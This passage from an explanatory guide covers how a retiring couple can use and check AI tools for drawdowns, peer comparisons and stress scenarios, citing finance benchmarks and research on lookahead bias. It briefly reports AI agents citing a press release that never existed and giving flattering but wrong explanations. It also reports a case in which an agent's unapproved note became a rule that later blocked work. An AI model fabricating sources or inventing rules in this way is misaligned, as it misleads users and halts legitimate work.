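Conventions may have lowered the volatility scores in *BacktestBench* too. Its written rules refer to yearly volatility, but the formula it lists doesn't convert daily volatility into yearly, which would multiply the result by about 16. A model that followed the rules when the reference answer followed the formula, or the reverse, would fail however good its code was. Definitions helped elsewhere in the benchmark. When Wang and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3.2 a library of standard indicators to consult, it identified the right ones 69% of the time, compared with 18% without the library. The couple can get the same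 benefit by pasting the drawdown formula into their request.

These models are all old. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, and today's models are probably much better at a five-line calculation. The couple can test the tool they use in a few minutes.

### Checking the number

A household can do these four checks in about an hour.

1. **Try the code on a series they have worked out by hand.** The example above will do, with the numbers changed so that the tool can't have seen the answer. They should add a series that starts at its peak (100, 90, 80), one that only rises, for which the drawdown is zero, and one that never recovers, for which the tool should say so instead of giving a recovery time.
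2. **Calculate the figure again independently.** A spreadsheet is enough. With the values in column A, they type `=MAX(A$1:A1)` in B1 and `=1-A1/B1` in C1, then copy both down. The largest number in column C is the maximum drawdown. Wang and colleagues did something similar for their reference answers. Two experts wrote the code separately, and the team accepted it only when both versions gave identical results on ten samples.
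3. **Run the code on a known episode.** With daily S&P 500 closes from 2007 to 2009, it should give 57%. The model may remember that figure, so the couple should look for the two dates and closing values in the output of the code. Yu, Li and You (2025), in *LiveTradeBench*, warn of a similar problem in tests of AI trading, where historical market data can leak information that the model shouldn't have.
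4. **Keep the code and the data.** The file should include the prices themselves, where they came from, the download date and the choices the couple made. Historical data change more than people expect. Dimson and colleagues note that some of their long-run figures differ from those in the previous year's edition because the databases behind them had changed.

The second check tests the result for the couple's own portfolio and the third tests the code, so both are necessary. None of the four checks would show that the couple had chosen the wrong index. To find that mistake, they have to compare the funds in the index with the ones on their account statement.

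### Why a correct figure can still mislead

Even a correct maximum drawdown comes from a small sample. A daily record since 1900 has more than 30,000 prices but very few great crashes. Dimson and colleagues link three of the six worst episodes for large stock markets since 1900 to the First World War, the Second World War and the oil shock of 1973 to 1974. Six episodes with such different causes are little help in predicting how deep the next one will be, and using daily instead of monthly prices doesn't add more episodes. The sample is even smaller for a whole retirement, because the 126 years since 1900 contain only four separate 30-year periods.

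The record also overrepresents markets that survived. In 1900 the world's stock market was spread fairly evenly between countries. The United States now makes up about 62% of it, and people study US history partly because it turned out so well. Dimson and colleagues find that shares beat bonds and cash in all 21 countries with unbroken records, but their database covers 35 markets, and an unbroken record suggests that nothing too terrible happened in that country. The trade publication Investment Officer points out that the data also include permanent losses, such as those of investors in Russia, who lost everything after the 1917 revolution.

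To reduce this bias, Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2022), in *Stocks for the long run*, collected returns from 39 developed countries between 1841 and 2019. They used a bootstrap, which builds many artificial histories from randomly drawn pieces of the real record. They estimate a 12% chance that a diversified share portfolio will lose value over 30 years, after inflation. That is about ten times the chance they get from US data alone. The estimate covers losses at the end of the 30 years, not drawdowns along the way, but a record that understates one will probably understate the other.

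The couple should read reassuring statistics about mixed portfolios with this in mind. According to Dimson and colleagues, shares and bonds have each lost more than 70% after inflation on several occasions since 1900, while a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds has never fallen by more than 50%. Mixing the two clearly helped, but the 50% limit can't hold for every country, given what happened in Russia. It also describes a portfolio with a smaller proportion of shares than the couple's 70%.

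Maximum drawdown also tends to grow with the length of the record, because it can never shrink as new data arrive and each extra year may bring a new worst fall. In *Maximum Drawdown*, Magdon-Ismail and Atiya (2004) worked out how maximum drawdown depends on average return and the Sharpe ratio, and proposed scaling rules for comparing funds with track records of different lengths. They model the logarithm of a price as a Brownian motion, a random path with a steady average growth rate and independent, normally distributed steps. When that growth rate is positive, the expected maximum drawdown rises with the logarithm of time.

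Bermin and Holm (2025), in *Limiting Distribution of the Maximum Drawdown for Brownian Motion with Positive Drift*, give a simple version for long records:

> expected maximum drawdown, in logarithms ≈ R × (ln(T ÷ τ) + 0.577)

Here T is the length of the record in years, R is σ² ÷ 2μ, τ is σ² ÷ 2μ², μ is the yearly growth rate and σ is the volatility. For an asset much like the S&P 500, Bermin and Holm take μ as 10% and σ as 20%, so R is 0.2 and τ is two years. When its results are converted back into percentages, the formula gives a typical maximum drawdown for the same asset of roughly 35% over 10 years, 48% over 30 years and 59% over 100 years. Bermin and Holm also calculate that the maximum drawdown has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding 52.3% over 10 years and 70.5% over 100 years. These figures are probably too low, because real markets have more extreme falls than a bell curve predicts.

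For this reason, a fund that opened in 2010 looks safer than one that opened in 2005, even if both track the same index. Through 2019, the newer fund's worst fall would be about 20% and the older fund's about 55%. The couple should compare funds only over the same dates.

They should also not treat the worst fall on record as the worst that can happen. If markets behave over the next 30 years just as they did over the last 30, then before anyone looks at the figures, the two periods are equally likely to contain the deeper crash. Even with a record of 120 years, the chance that the next 30 will bring a deeper crash than any on record is about one in five.

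## Comparing with peers

A fund that once fell by 36% may have been badly run, or it may have fallen about as much as every similar fund. To find out, the couple can compare it with a peer group, which is the set of funds, companies or households chosen as the standard of comparison. Analysts compare companies in the same way, for example to check whether a company that issues bonds owes more than its competitors. An AI tool can do most of the work, but it can't settle which peers belong in the group, because several choices may be reasonable and different choices can reverse the result.

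### The five steps

| Step | For the couple's fund | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the peer group | Decide whether to compare it with funds that hold a similar proportion of shares or with funds for people about to retire | Judgement |
| Collect the same measure for each member | Find every fund's maximum drawdown over the same dates | Clerical |
| Put the figures on one basis | Convert them all to month-end values in dollars, after fees, with income reinvested | Clerical, once someone has set the rules |
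| Rank | Sort the funds from the smallest fall to the largest | Clerical |
| Explain the differences | Work out whether a fund fell less because it held fewer shares, held different ones or was lucky | Judgement, with help from further calculations |

One reason to use a tool is consistency. Lozovoy (2026) points out in *What Broke When We Put AI Into Our Research Process* that an analyst who studies one company in spring and another in autumn may ask different questions about each. Lozovoy's team used AI to put about twenty companies through the same questions in the same order. They kept the evidence from company filings (the reports that public companies must give regulators), the calculations and the judgements separate. The couple can ask for the same separation, with one table for the figures and their sources, another for the calculations, and a written explanation below.

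### One fund against two peer groups

Suppose the couple's fund holds 70% in shares and fell 36% in a crash (all figures in this example are invented). They could compare it with funds that hold 60% to 80% in shares, which take similar risks. They could also compare it with funds for people about to retire, since they are about to retire. Each group contained nine other funds when the crash began, and four in each group closed in the years after it.

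| Peer group | Falls of funds still open | Falls of funds that later closed | Median fall, all nine | Median fall, open funds only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 80% in shares | 31%, 33%, 35%, 39%, 42% | 44%, 47%, 50%, 55% | 42% | 35% |
| For people about to retire | 22%, 25%, 27%, 29%, 38% | 12%, 14%, 15%, 17% | 22% | 27% |

The couple's fund looks fairly safe among funds with a similar proportion of shares, because it fell six percentage points less than the median. It looks risky among funds for people about to retire, because it fell 14 points more than the median there. Both comparisons are correct. The couple should use the funds with similar shareholdings to judge whether the managers did a good job with this kind of portfolio, and the retirement funds to see whether people at their stage usually take this much risk.

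A tool that builds its peer group from a current list of funds will miss the ones that closed. This causes survivorship bias, the distortion from studying only the members of a group that lasted. In the group with 60% to 80% in shares, the funds that closed had fallen furthest, so leaving them out cuts the median fall from 42% to 35% and makes the couple's fund look slightly worse than its peers. Among the retirement funds, the ones that closed were the cautious ones, whose investors left during the boom that followed. Leaving them out raises the median fall from 22% to 27%, which makes the couple's fund look better by comparison.

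The bias matters more if the couple ask how risky a whole type of fund is. If they looked only at the survivors, they would think that funds with 60% to 80% in shares lost between 31% and 42% in this crash, but four of the nine lost more than 42%. Funds tend to close after bad results, so survivorship bias usually makes a type of fund look better than it was. To avoid it, the couple can ask for every fund that existed on the first day of the period, including those that later closed or merged. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's public database, EDGAR, keeps the old filings of closed funds, though searching them takes longer than reading a current ranking.

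### How well models work with company filings

Finance Agent, a benchmark from the testing company Vals AI, gives the most direct evidence on the clerical steps. Its questions about public companies' filings resemble the work of a junior analyst at an investment bank. Version 2 has 927 questions (Vals AI, *Finance Agent v2*). Models have two hours for each question and six tools, including EDGAR search, a calculator and share-price histories.

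Every question has a list of weighted checks. Some are dealbreakers, meaning facts or numbers that a satisfactory answer must get right. Under partial credit, an answer that fails a dealbreaker scores zero, and any other answer earns marks for the checks it passes. Under strict scoring, which Vals AI calls all-pass, an answer scores 100% if it passes every check and zero if it doesn't. For example, a model that ranks a group of banks correctly but leaves out a comment worth 20% of the marks gets 80% under partial credit and zero under strict scoring.

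By the end of October 2026, the highest scores on version 2 were 65.4% with partial credit and 55.8% under strict scoring, which counts only complete and correct answers. The best partial-credit score varied widely by question type.

| Type of question | Example | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| General qualitative | Compare how Walmart, Costco and Target prioritise investment, dividends and debt | 83% |
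| General quantitative | Compare how many days' worth of stock Home Depot and Lowe's hold | 82% |
| Market analysis | Measure how a company's shares reacted to news of a sale | 80% |
| Adjustments | Reconcile official earnings with a company's own adjusted figure | 61% |
| Comparables | Rank large US banks by how far their capital exceeds the regulatory minimum | 52% |
| Precedents | Collect the prices paid in past takeovers as multiples of earnings | 50% |
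| Financial modelling | Estimate a company's value from forecasts of its cash flow | 35% |

Comparables analysis is the task closest to a peer comparison. Models did well at finding or summarising what companies had reported, but much worse at adjusting figures from several companies to make them comparable, for example by adding a debt that appears only in a footnote.

Version 2.1 has since replaced version 2. On 19 November 2026, Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* listed Claude Fable 5.2 first with 69.5%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon with 68.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 67.9%. The higher top score is weak evidence of progress, because the same models also score higher on the new version. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, had scored 58.6% on version 2. Scores within version 2 are clearer evidence. Claude Opus 4.7, which had led the easier version 1.1 as recently as May, scored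 51.5%, 14 points below the eventual leader.

None of these scores measures how well a model chooses peers. Vals AI accepts only questions with one unambiguous answer, which rules out asking whether Costco belongs in the same group as Walmart. Many of the questions it does accept name the companies to compare, so the model doesn't have to choose them.

A model can also give the wrong explanation for a correct number. In an example from Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*, a model had to calculate the change in the number of shares Netflix bought back between the last quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2024. It correctly found a fall of 79%, from 5.48 million shares to 1.17 million, but said that higher share prices were the main cause. The monthly figures in the same answer imply that Netflix also cut its spending from about $2.5 billion to $0.9 billion. Lower spending alone would have reduced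 the number of shares by 64%, compared with 42% for higher prices alone. The answer still got full marks because the reference answer contained only the share counts and the percentage.

### AI research reports and analysts' reports

An analyst's report on a company draws on all five steps. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues at JPMorganChase collected 100 such reports from two research firms, covering 25 large US companies over two quarters of 2025. They had four AI research agents write reports on the same companies, with instructions based on each firm's format. GPT-5 then graded the reports from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). In a small trial, its grading had matched human experts' on 80% of the pairs of reports compared.

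Analysts at the better-known firm averaged 2.84, and the best agent, Gemini, averaged 2.31. The gap was smaller for the other firm, at 1.96 to 1.78. The agents' reports contained nearly all the required sections but followed the same template for every company. For Apple, the analysts forecast how many iPhones it would sell, while the agents forecast only company-wide totals. The analysts also valued companies under good and bad conditions, whereas the agents usually gave a single price. Some agents' reports contradicted themselves. One assumed that revenue would grow by 8% a year, but its table implied about 10%.

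The forecasting results were more mixed. The better-known firm's revenue forecasts were off by 11% on average, compared with 19% for the best agent, but its forecasts of free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) were much worse than any agent's. The agents may have had an unfair advantage because Haque and colleagues ran them after the analysts had published, in some cases after the actual results were out, and relied on instructions to keep them from using later information.

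The agents ran on models from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how today's models forecast. *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the startup, Samaya, beat Wall Street's earnings estimates 40 times out of 50. Longer tasks with messier evidence are still difficult for models. *DeepFinance* (Sonwalkar, 2026) tested models on 21 investment-banking and private-equity tasks that take a professional 27 hours on average, each with about 19 files. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, met 57.6% of the experts' criteria. Models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs, or found evidence that mattered to the decision and then didn't act on it.

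GPT-6 Astra ranked only 31st on version 2.1 of Finance Agent. The two benchmarks use different tasks and give models different tools, so the couple shouldn't choose an AI tool based on a single ranking.

### Faults to look for

Mismatched financial years are easy to miss because the labels look the same. Walmart's fiscal 2025 ended on 31 January 2025. Target calls almost the same twelve months fiscal 2024, and Costco's fiscal 2025 ended on 31 August 2025. A table headed "2025" could therefore set Walmart's results beside Target's from a year later. A column that gives a year but no end date is a warning sign.

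Definitions of debt and earnings also differ. If a retailer has 4 billion dollars of loans, owes 3 billion in future rent and earns 2 billion a year, its debt is 2 times its earnings without the rent and 3.5 times with it. The choice of definition can also put a ratio on the other side of a legal threshold. US health insurers can owe customers a rebate when their medical costs for some kinds of plan fall below 85% of premiums. In a sample answer that Vals AI published, the insurer Centene's medical costs in 2020 were 86.2% of its premiums, but only 83.1% of its premiums and service revenue combined. The couple should be suspicious if a table lists "debt" or "earnings" without a definition, or if two sources give very different ratios for the same company.

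Some figures have no source or cite one that doesn't support them. Haque and colleagues found that the cited pages supported between 41% and 86% of the agents' claims, depending on the agent and the report format. One agent wrote that a British investigation into Amazon had closed in February 2024, but the government page it cited gave the date as 3 November. Another claim, about a real takeover, linked to a press release that never existed. Analysts' reports are hard to check too, because they often give no citations. When Haque and colleagues had a model search for evidence, it marked about 5% of the claims from the better-known firm as errors, though some of these were rounding differences.

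A tool may also pick peers because they are well known. Asked for companies similar to a small regional bank, it might list JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, which appear in far more text than the bank's real competitors. The couple has reason to suspect this if the list comes with no rule for choosing companies, or if the names change when they ask again.

### Checking the comparison

The couple should write down the criteria for the peer group before they see any results. For their fund, the group might be all US funds that held 60% to 80% in shares on a given date and had at least 100 million dollars in assets, whether or not they still exist. If they set the criteria afterwards, they could find a reason to drop any fund whose results they didn't like.

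They should also record which criteria they have approved. In Lozovoy's project, two sentences that an AI agent had written as a working thought ended up in the record of rules. Nobody had approved them, but later agents treated them as a rule, which eventually stopped a piece of work. The tool should also list the funds for which it found no figures, since a fund missing from the table may have closed.

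Next, the couple should check a sample of the figures against company filings or the funds' own annual reports. If four of 40 figures are wrong, checking ten at random gives them about a 70% chance of finding at least one error, and checking twenty gives them about a 95% chance. They should also check the figures that decide the ranking, which are the highest, the lowest and those next to their own fund. If they find a mistake in a definition or a date, they should check the whole column, because the tool may have repeated it for every fund.

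Finally, they can run the comparison again with a second peer group that they could defend just as well. If their fund does well in both, its ranking doesn't depend on a convenient choice of peers. If the ranking reverses, they shouldn't use either result until they have decided which question they want the comparison to answer.

### Why other households are a poor guide

The couple may also want to know what households like theirs hold. Even a perfect answer wouldn't tell them how much risk they can take. Suppose a survey found that 60-year-olds with a million dollars hold 55% of it in shares on average. Half of them might hold 70% and have pensions that cover their bills, while the other half hold 40% and have no pension. The average would describe neither group, and a tool that matched households only by age and wealth wouldn't distinguish them.

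Other people's portfolios also don't show that those people chose well. After a long rise in share prices, anyone who hasn't rebalanced holds more in shares than they planned, so a whole age group can end up taking more risk without deciding to. The comparison is also subject to survivorship bias, because the couple are more likely to hear from friends whose shares paid for a comfortable retirement than from people who ran short and went back to work.

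Comparing the couple with similar households can still be useful. If similar households hold 50% in shares and the couple hold 70%, the couple should be able to explain the difference by their own bills, pensions and debts.

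## Modelling scenarios and choosing which ones count

Past losses and peer comparisons describe what has already happened, but the couple will spend their savings in the future. They can prepare for it with scenarios, which are specified courses of events. An AI tool can quickly calculate how each scenario would affect their portfolio, and the couple can check the calculation. Deciding which scenarios their plan has to survive is a separate job, and it depends on what they can't afford to lose.

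### Three ways to calculate

| Method | What it does | Inputs | What a tool can build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic stress test | Applies one fixed set of changes to the portfolio | Holdings, and the assumed change in each | A spreadsheet with one row for each scenario |
| Monte Carlo simulation | Draws thousands of random futures from assumed returns | Average returns, volatilities, correlations, the shape of the distribution, spending, fees and number of years | A program that counts how often the money runs out |
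| Block resampling | Joins randomly chosen stretches of real history into new histories | Past returns for every asset, a block length, spending, fees and number of years | The same program, with real returns in place of invented ones |

The couple have $700,000 in shares and $300,000 in bonds. A deterministic stress test shows what they would have left after each of three falls in share prices if their bonds kept their value.

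| Fall in shares | Shares left | Bonds | Total | Similar fall in the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | $455,000 | $300,000 | $755,000 | February to March 2020 (34%) |
| 50% | $350,000 | $300,000 | $650,000 | 1973 to 1974 (48%), 2000 to 2002 (49%) |
| 85% | $105,000 | $300,000 | $405,000 | 1929 to 1932 (86%) |

Bonds don't always keep their value when shares fall. In 2022, US shares lost about 18% and US bonds about 13%, which would have left the couple with 835,000 dollars. The table also treats each fall as instant. The one that began in 1929 took nearly three years, and by the end the couple would have withdrawn about 100,000 dollars, leaving about 305,000. (Consumer prices fell by about a fifth over the same period, so they could have managed on less.)

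A Monte Carlo simulation does take time into account. This Python program follows the couple for 35 years, from ages 61 to 95. All its figures are adjusted for inflation, so the couple's spending stays at 36,000 dollars.

```
import random
failures = 0
for path in range(10_000):
    wealth = 1_000_000
    for year in range(35):
        wealth -= 36_000
        if wealth < 0:
            failures += 1
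            break
        wealth *= 1 + random.gauss(0.04, 0.12)
print(failures / 10_000)
```

For each simulated year, the program subtracts the couple's spending, then draws a random return from a bell curve with an average of 4% and a volatility of 12%. It prints the proportion of simulated futures in which the money runs out.

The order of returns matters. Suppose the portfolio earns 3% every year except one, when it loses 35%. If the bad year comes first, the couple run out of money at 85. If it comes last, they still have about 361,000 dollars at the end. A simulation includes thousands of different orders, while a calculation based on the average return does not show this effect.

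Simulating 10,000 futures keeps the random error small. If the true chance of running out is 10%, the program will usually show a figure between 9.4% and 10.6%. The assumptions can cause much larger errors. Suppose shares return 5% a year on average with a volatility of 16%. If returns follow a bell curve, the chance that shares lose at least half their value in a given year is about 1 in 3,400. If they follow a distribution with the same average and volatility but more extreme years (Student's t with four degrees of freedom), the chance is about 1 in 240. A tool may use the bell curve without this appearing in its output, so the couple should ask which distribution it used.

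Block resampling doesn't require choosing a distribution. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulates markets by drawing blocks that average 20 trading days from the returns of 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022. Each block keeps real days in their original order, so the simulated markets include extreme days, and turbulent days tend to cluster. Each block also uses the same dates for every company, so shares that fell together in a crisis fall together in the simulation. The couple would need blocks of a year or more to keep most of a long crash in one block.

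Resampling can only rearrange recorded returns. The US market as a whole never fell 85% between 1990 and 2022, so a simulation based on those years can produce such a fall only by joining several crashes. Two consecutive falls of 50% produce a total loss of 75%, and three produce a loss of 87.5%.

### How well AI tools build financial models

Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* tests whether AI agents can build the spreadsheet models that investment banks and private equity firms use. Each task would take an expert at least five hours. Agents do every task twice, once by filling in a template and once from a blank workbook. A grading model checks the blank-workbook versions for correct numbers, correct cell references in formulas, and a layout that follows the industry's conventions.

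Claude Opus 4.8 passed 87% of the formula checks but only 61% of the number checks. In the last results for version 1.0, from October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first with an overall score of 76.7%, passing 89% of the formula checks and 64% of the number checks. Vals AI explains that a formula passes if it refers to the right cells, even if a mistake in one of those cells makes the resulting number wrong.

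The same thing could happen with the couple's stress test. Multiplying the value of their shares by 65% is correct. But if the cell for shares contains the whole million instead of 700,000 dollars, the spreadsheet will show 950,000 dollars left after a 35% fall instead of 755,000.

Nearly all the agents did worst on models of leveraged buyouts and on valuations based on future cash flows, where each calculation depends on the one before, so errors carry forward. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70% on both, compared with 87% on summaries of company data. A retirement plan is a similar but much simpler chain of calculations. Vals AI says even high-scoring work is substantial but incomplete, and not ready for a client.

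Version 1.1 uses a newer model as the grader. Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks* reports scores on this version of 77.4% for Claude Fable 5.2, 76.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 76.0% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The leading models are close together, and the top score is about the same as before.

As with the drawdown code, the couple can test their program on inputs with known answers. If they set the average return and the volatility to zero, every simulated future should fail in the 28th year, because 27 years of spending uses up $972,000. If they set the return to a steady 4%, none should fail, because the portfolio earns more than they spend. Neither test shows whether 4% is a sensible return to assume.

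### Why data can't choose the scenarios

If the couple asked a tool to rank scenarios by probability and prepared for all those above some cutoff, their choice of severe scenarios would depend mainly on the assumptions behind the probabilities. There have been too few great crashes to show which assumptions are right.

Markets also change. For most of the period from 2000 to 2020, US government bonds tended to rise when shares fell, so a simulation based on those years treats bonds as protection against falls in shares. In 2022, high inflation and rising interest rates pushed both down. The couple can't tell from the data which pattern will be more common during their retirement.

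Even if everyone agreed on the probabilities, households would need to prepare for different things. Suppose there were a 2% chance of an 85% fall in share prices in the next 30 years. A couple whose pensions covered their essentials might reasonably ignore it, but the couple in this example would have to withdraw 36,000 dollars a year from the remaining 405,000, or nearly 9% in the first year. They can't prepare fully for everything, because holding fewer shares protects them from a crash but makes it harder to keep up with inflation.

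Central banks face the same problem when they test whether banks and funds could survive a crisis. In June 2026, the Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) set out a "severe, but plausible" five-year global recession. Milliken (2026) reports that it begins with an unspecified geopolitical shock that disrupts the supply of technology hardware. The British economy shrinks by 4% and interest rates rise to 7%. The Bank said the scenario was not a prediction.

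Official tests usually rely on one such scenario or a few. In *MuSE*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper, Brautigam, Figueres and colleagues point out that discussions among the institutions involved can influence how severe a scenario is, and that a single scenario may miss important risks. They instead propose a statistical system, which doesn't use an LLM, to generate thousands of three-year scenarios.

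The system first simulates years by drawing days at random from the historical record, using the same day for every financial series to preserve the links between them. It can draw more often from a chosen crisis, or keep only the simulated years in which, for example, share prices fell by at least a set amount. A second model then estimates what would happen to growth and prices. When Brautigam and colleagues applied the scenarios to euro area banks, those that began with a stock market crash or a government debt crisis did the most damage. But people still had to choose which past crises to draw on and how severe the scenarios should be.

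The ECB (2026) considers it more realistic to identify weaknesses and the types of shock that might expose them than to predict what will trigger a crisis or when. The couple can likewise see that a share crash and a large bill in the same year would be dangerous, without knowing which year shares will crash.

### Starting from the outcome to avoid

Reverse stress testing begins with an unacceptable outcome and works back to what could cause it. Brautigam and colleagues mention earlier research that used Monte Carlo simulations in this way to find the point at which a bank would fail.

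For the couple, the unacceptable outcome might be having less than 500,000 dollars, an illustrative figure that would depend on their capacity for loss. If nothing else goes wrong, shares would have to fall by 71%, because 500,000 is 71% of 700,000. Other losses would lower this threshold. For example, the couple might have to repay 100,000 dollars of a loan they guaranteed for their daughter.

| What else goes wrong | Fall in shares that leaves 500,000 dollars |
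|---|---|
| Nothing | 71% |
| Bonds fall by 20% | 63% |
| The couple have to repay 100,000 dollars of the loan | 57% |
| Both | 49% |

In the US, only the crash of 1929 to 1932 was as deep as the first fall. The third matches the financial crisis, and the last matches the crash of 2000 to 2002. The couple might have dismissed a 71% fall as too unlikely to plan for, but a crash like the one of 2000 to 2002 would do the same damage if it came with two other pieces of bad luck.

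The outcome could also happen without a crash. If the portfolio stayed at 1,000,000 dollars after withdrawals while prices rose by 7% a year, it would be worth about 508,000 in today's money after ten years and 475,000 after eleven. Something similar happened in the US between January 1973 and August 1982, when consumer prices more than doubled and the S&P 500 ended lower than it began.

An AI tool can also search for the most plausible way to reach a given loss. If returns follow a bell curve and their averages are small enough to ignore, there is a formula for it:

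> x = −L × Σw ÷ (wᵀΣw)

Here x is the list of changes in each asset, L is the loss, w is the list of portfolio weights, and Σ is a table of how much each asset varies and how closely the assets move together. Suppose shares have a volatility of 16% and bonds 6%. If the two are uncorrelated, the most plausible way for the couple to lose half their money is for shares to fall by 70% and bonds by 4%. If the correlation is 0.5, the most plausible way is for shares to fall by 65% and bonds by 15%.

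The formula's accuracy depends on its assumptions about how assets move together in a crisis. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) warns that a model can match assets' usual behaviour and correlations and still get the mechanism of a crisis wrong. It proposes starting from observed cases and making them more extreme while keeping the combinations that cause large losses. This method reproduced the distribution of severe losses well in tests on two models of financial networks. The couple can do something similar by asking for a worse version of 2022, in which shares and bonds fall together, as well as a worse version of 2008.

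### Scenarios written by AI

LLMs can suggest causes that a statistical model has no data for, such as a new tax on retirement accounts or a fraud at the firm that holds the couple's funds. The research suggests LLMs are more useful for describing such events than for estimating how bad they would be.

*LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (Soleimani, 2025) reports the most detailed test. Soleimani asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and a much older and smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, for severe scenarios for the G7 economies. The prompt had 30 versions, some of which included recent news or data on similar countries. Each scenario had to give economic growth, inflation and a central bank interest rate. A separate model turned these into portfolio losses, using links between the economy and markets that Soleimani had chosen rather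 than estimated.

Across 2,420 usable scenarios, severity depended more on the wording of the prompt than on anything else. When a prompt gave a range for severity, GPT-5.6 Luna stayed close to it. Without a range, its recessions were 1.6 percentage points milder. News and other background made a difference only when the prompt left the size of the shock open. How alarming a scenario's description was had only a weak link to how bad its numbers were.

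Llama 3.1 8B's output contradicted itself in 90% of cases. For example, it gave an interest rate that didn't match the stated change. GPT-5.6 Luna's arithmetic was consistent. When Soleimani ran GPT-5.6 Luna a second time, the individual scenarios changed, but the average effect on losses was almost identical. This stability doesn't show that the severity was right, because the prompts were the same both times. Soleimani concludes that people should set the severity and use LLMs to write the story and identify the parts of the economy affected.

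*A SPOT in the dark*, by Kellner, Lang and colleagues at the ECB, uses an LLM to look for possible triggers in the news. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini more than a million *Financial Times* articles published since 2005. The model first picked out articles about the economy or finance, then those describing something that could seriously harm the euro area within a year. It rated the probability and severity of each possible trigger, each from 0 to 3. The researchers multiplied the two ratings and averaged the results over all articles, counting articles with no trigger as zero.

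The resulting indicator rose before the financial crisis of 2008, the euro area debt crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic. It also improved estimates of how bad a downturn could be, especially when combined with measures of existing weaknesses such as high debt. Its success with past crises is less convincing because GPT-4o mini's training data run to October 2023 and so cover all three. A household could use the same approach on a small scale by having a tool search the news each year for dangers missing from the household's list.

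### Hindsight that looks like foresight

If the couple ask a tool to name the main dangers facing a retiree in January 2007, it will probably mention American mortgages. Its training data include thousands of accounts of the crash that followed, so this answer doesn't show that it could have predicted the crash. Backtests of AI trading have the same problem, because a model that has memorised which shares rose can seem good at choosing them.

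One test is to compare results before and after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data end. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, describes a study, *Profit Mirage*, in which the agents' Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62% after the cutoff. A change in market conditions may explain part of the fall. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives more direct evidence, using a measure of how likely Llama 3.3 70B was to have memorised each event. Before the model's cutoff in December 2023, its forecasts were more useful when that likelihood was high, but this relationship disappeared in 2024.

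Another test is to hide the names and dates. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, had AI agents trade shares in large Chinese companies using only prices and figures calculated from them. In one check, a model that could see the companies' codes recommended buying more shares in one company because it was a "defensive blue-chip", which was not in the data. When the researchers gave the model the same numbers with invented codes, it declined to trade in all 25 trials.

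Ten leading models traded over January 2024 to April 2026 with names and dates hidden from them. Movements in the whole market and in broad types of share explained most of their returns. The best model's skill at picking shares was close to zero, and the other nine did worse.

Memory makes a backtest hard to interpret even when it doesn't inflate the result. When Zhu and colleagues ran another model over shorter periods, it lost about 2% with or without the real names. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* also cites a study in which hiding company names in headlines improved returns even for the years covered by the training data, because the model's knowledge of each company interfered with its analysis.

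Telling a model to ignore later information in its training data is a weak safeguard. Kellner and colleagues relied on such an instruction for their news indicator, but the survey reports that this approach failed in a trading study, whereas training models only on earlier text worked. The best evidence for the indicator is therefore its record since October 2023, a period that includes a rise in geopolitical triggers in 2026 because of war in the Middle East.

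Many published studies don't rule out these problems. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies that tested AI trading systems. Only 50 reported keeping their data in time order when splitting it for building and testing, and only 47 reported including trading costs. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites research in which much of the apparent outperformance disappeared after corrections for hindsight and survivorship bias.

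If a company tells the couple that its AI would have avoided the 2008 crash, they should ask how the model did after its training cutoff. They can judge each future scenario by whether it describes a believable chain of events that would hurt their finances.

### When many people use the same model

A couple listing financial risks on their own will probably think of the last crisis and one or two personal worries. An AI tool can suggest fifty in a minute. That is a large gain, but millions of people may be getting similar lists, and they could all miss the same event or react in the same way to one they foresaw.

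Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how similarly models behave. They gave seven LLMs 64 trading situations and removed the part of each decision that was a response to the gap between a share's price and its true value. If the models' remaining decisions were independent, they would cancel out as more models took part. If the decisions are correlated, some of the variation remains however many models there are:

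> variance of the average = (1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²

Here σ² is the variance for one model, ρ is the average correlation between models and N is the number of models. In the experiment, the variance was 0.021 for one model, and adding more models could never reduce it below 0.010. This implies a correlation of about 0.48. With that correlation, three models are equivalent to about 1.5 independent opinions, and the maximum is about 2.1, however many models are used. The figures come from trading decisions, so they are only a rough guide to how much lists of scenarios overlap.

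More capable models made more similar decisions, and models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies. Asking a rival company's chatbot may therefore add less variety than the couple expect.

Whether this similarity is harmful depends on the information the models share. In simulated markets, Ross and colleagues found that prices stayed closer to true values when LLMs replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when all the traders were LLMs and all received false commentary that the shares were worth 25% to 30% less than the stated value, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders.

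Other evidence is more reassuring. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) of the US Federal Reserve used AI agents to repeat classic experiments on herding, which is when people ignore their own information and copy others. The agents relied more on their own information than people had, though some changes to the experiment led them to herd. The Bank of England is running its own simulations to test whether herding by AI agents could worsen a market fall, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

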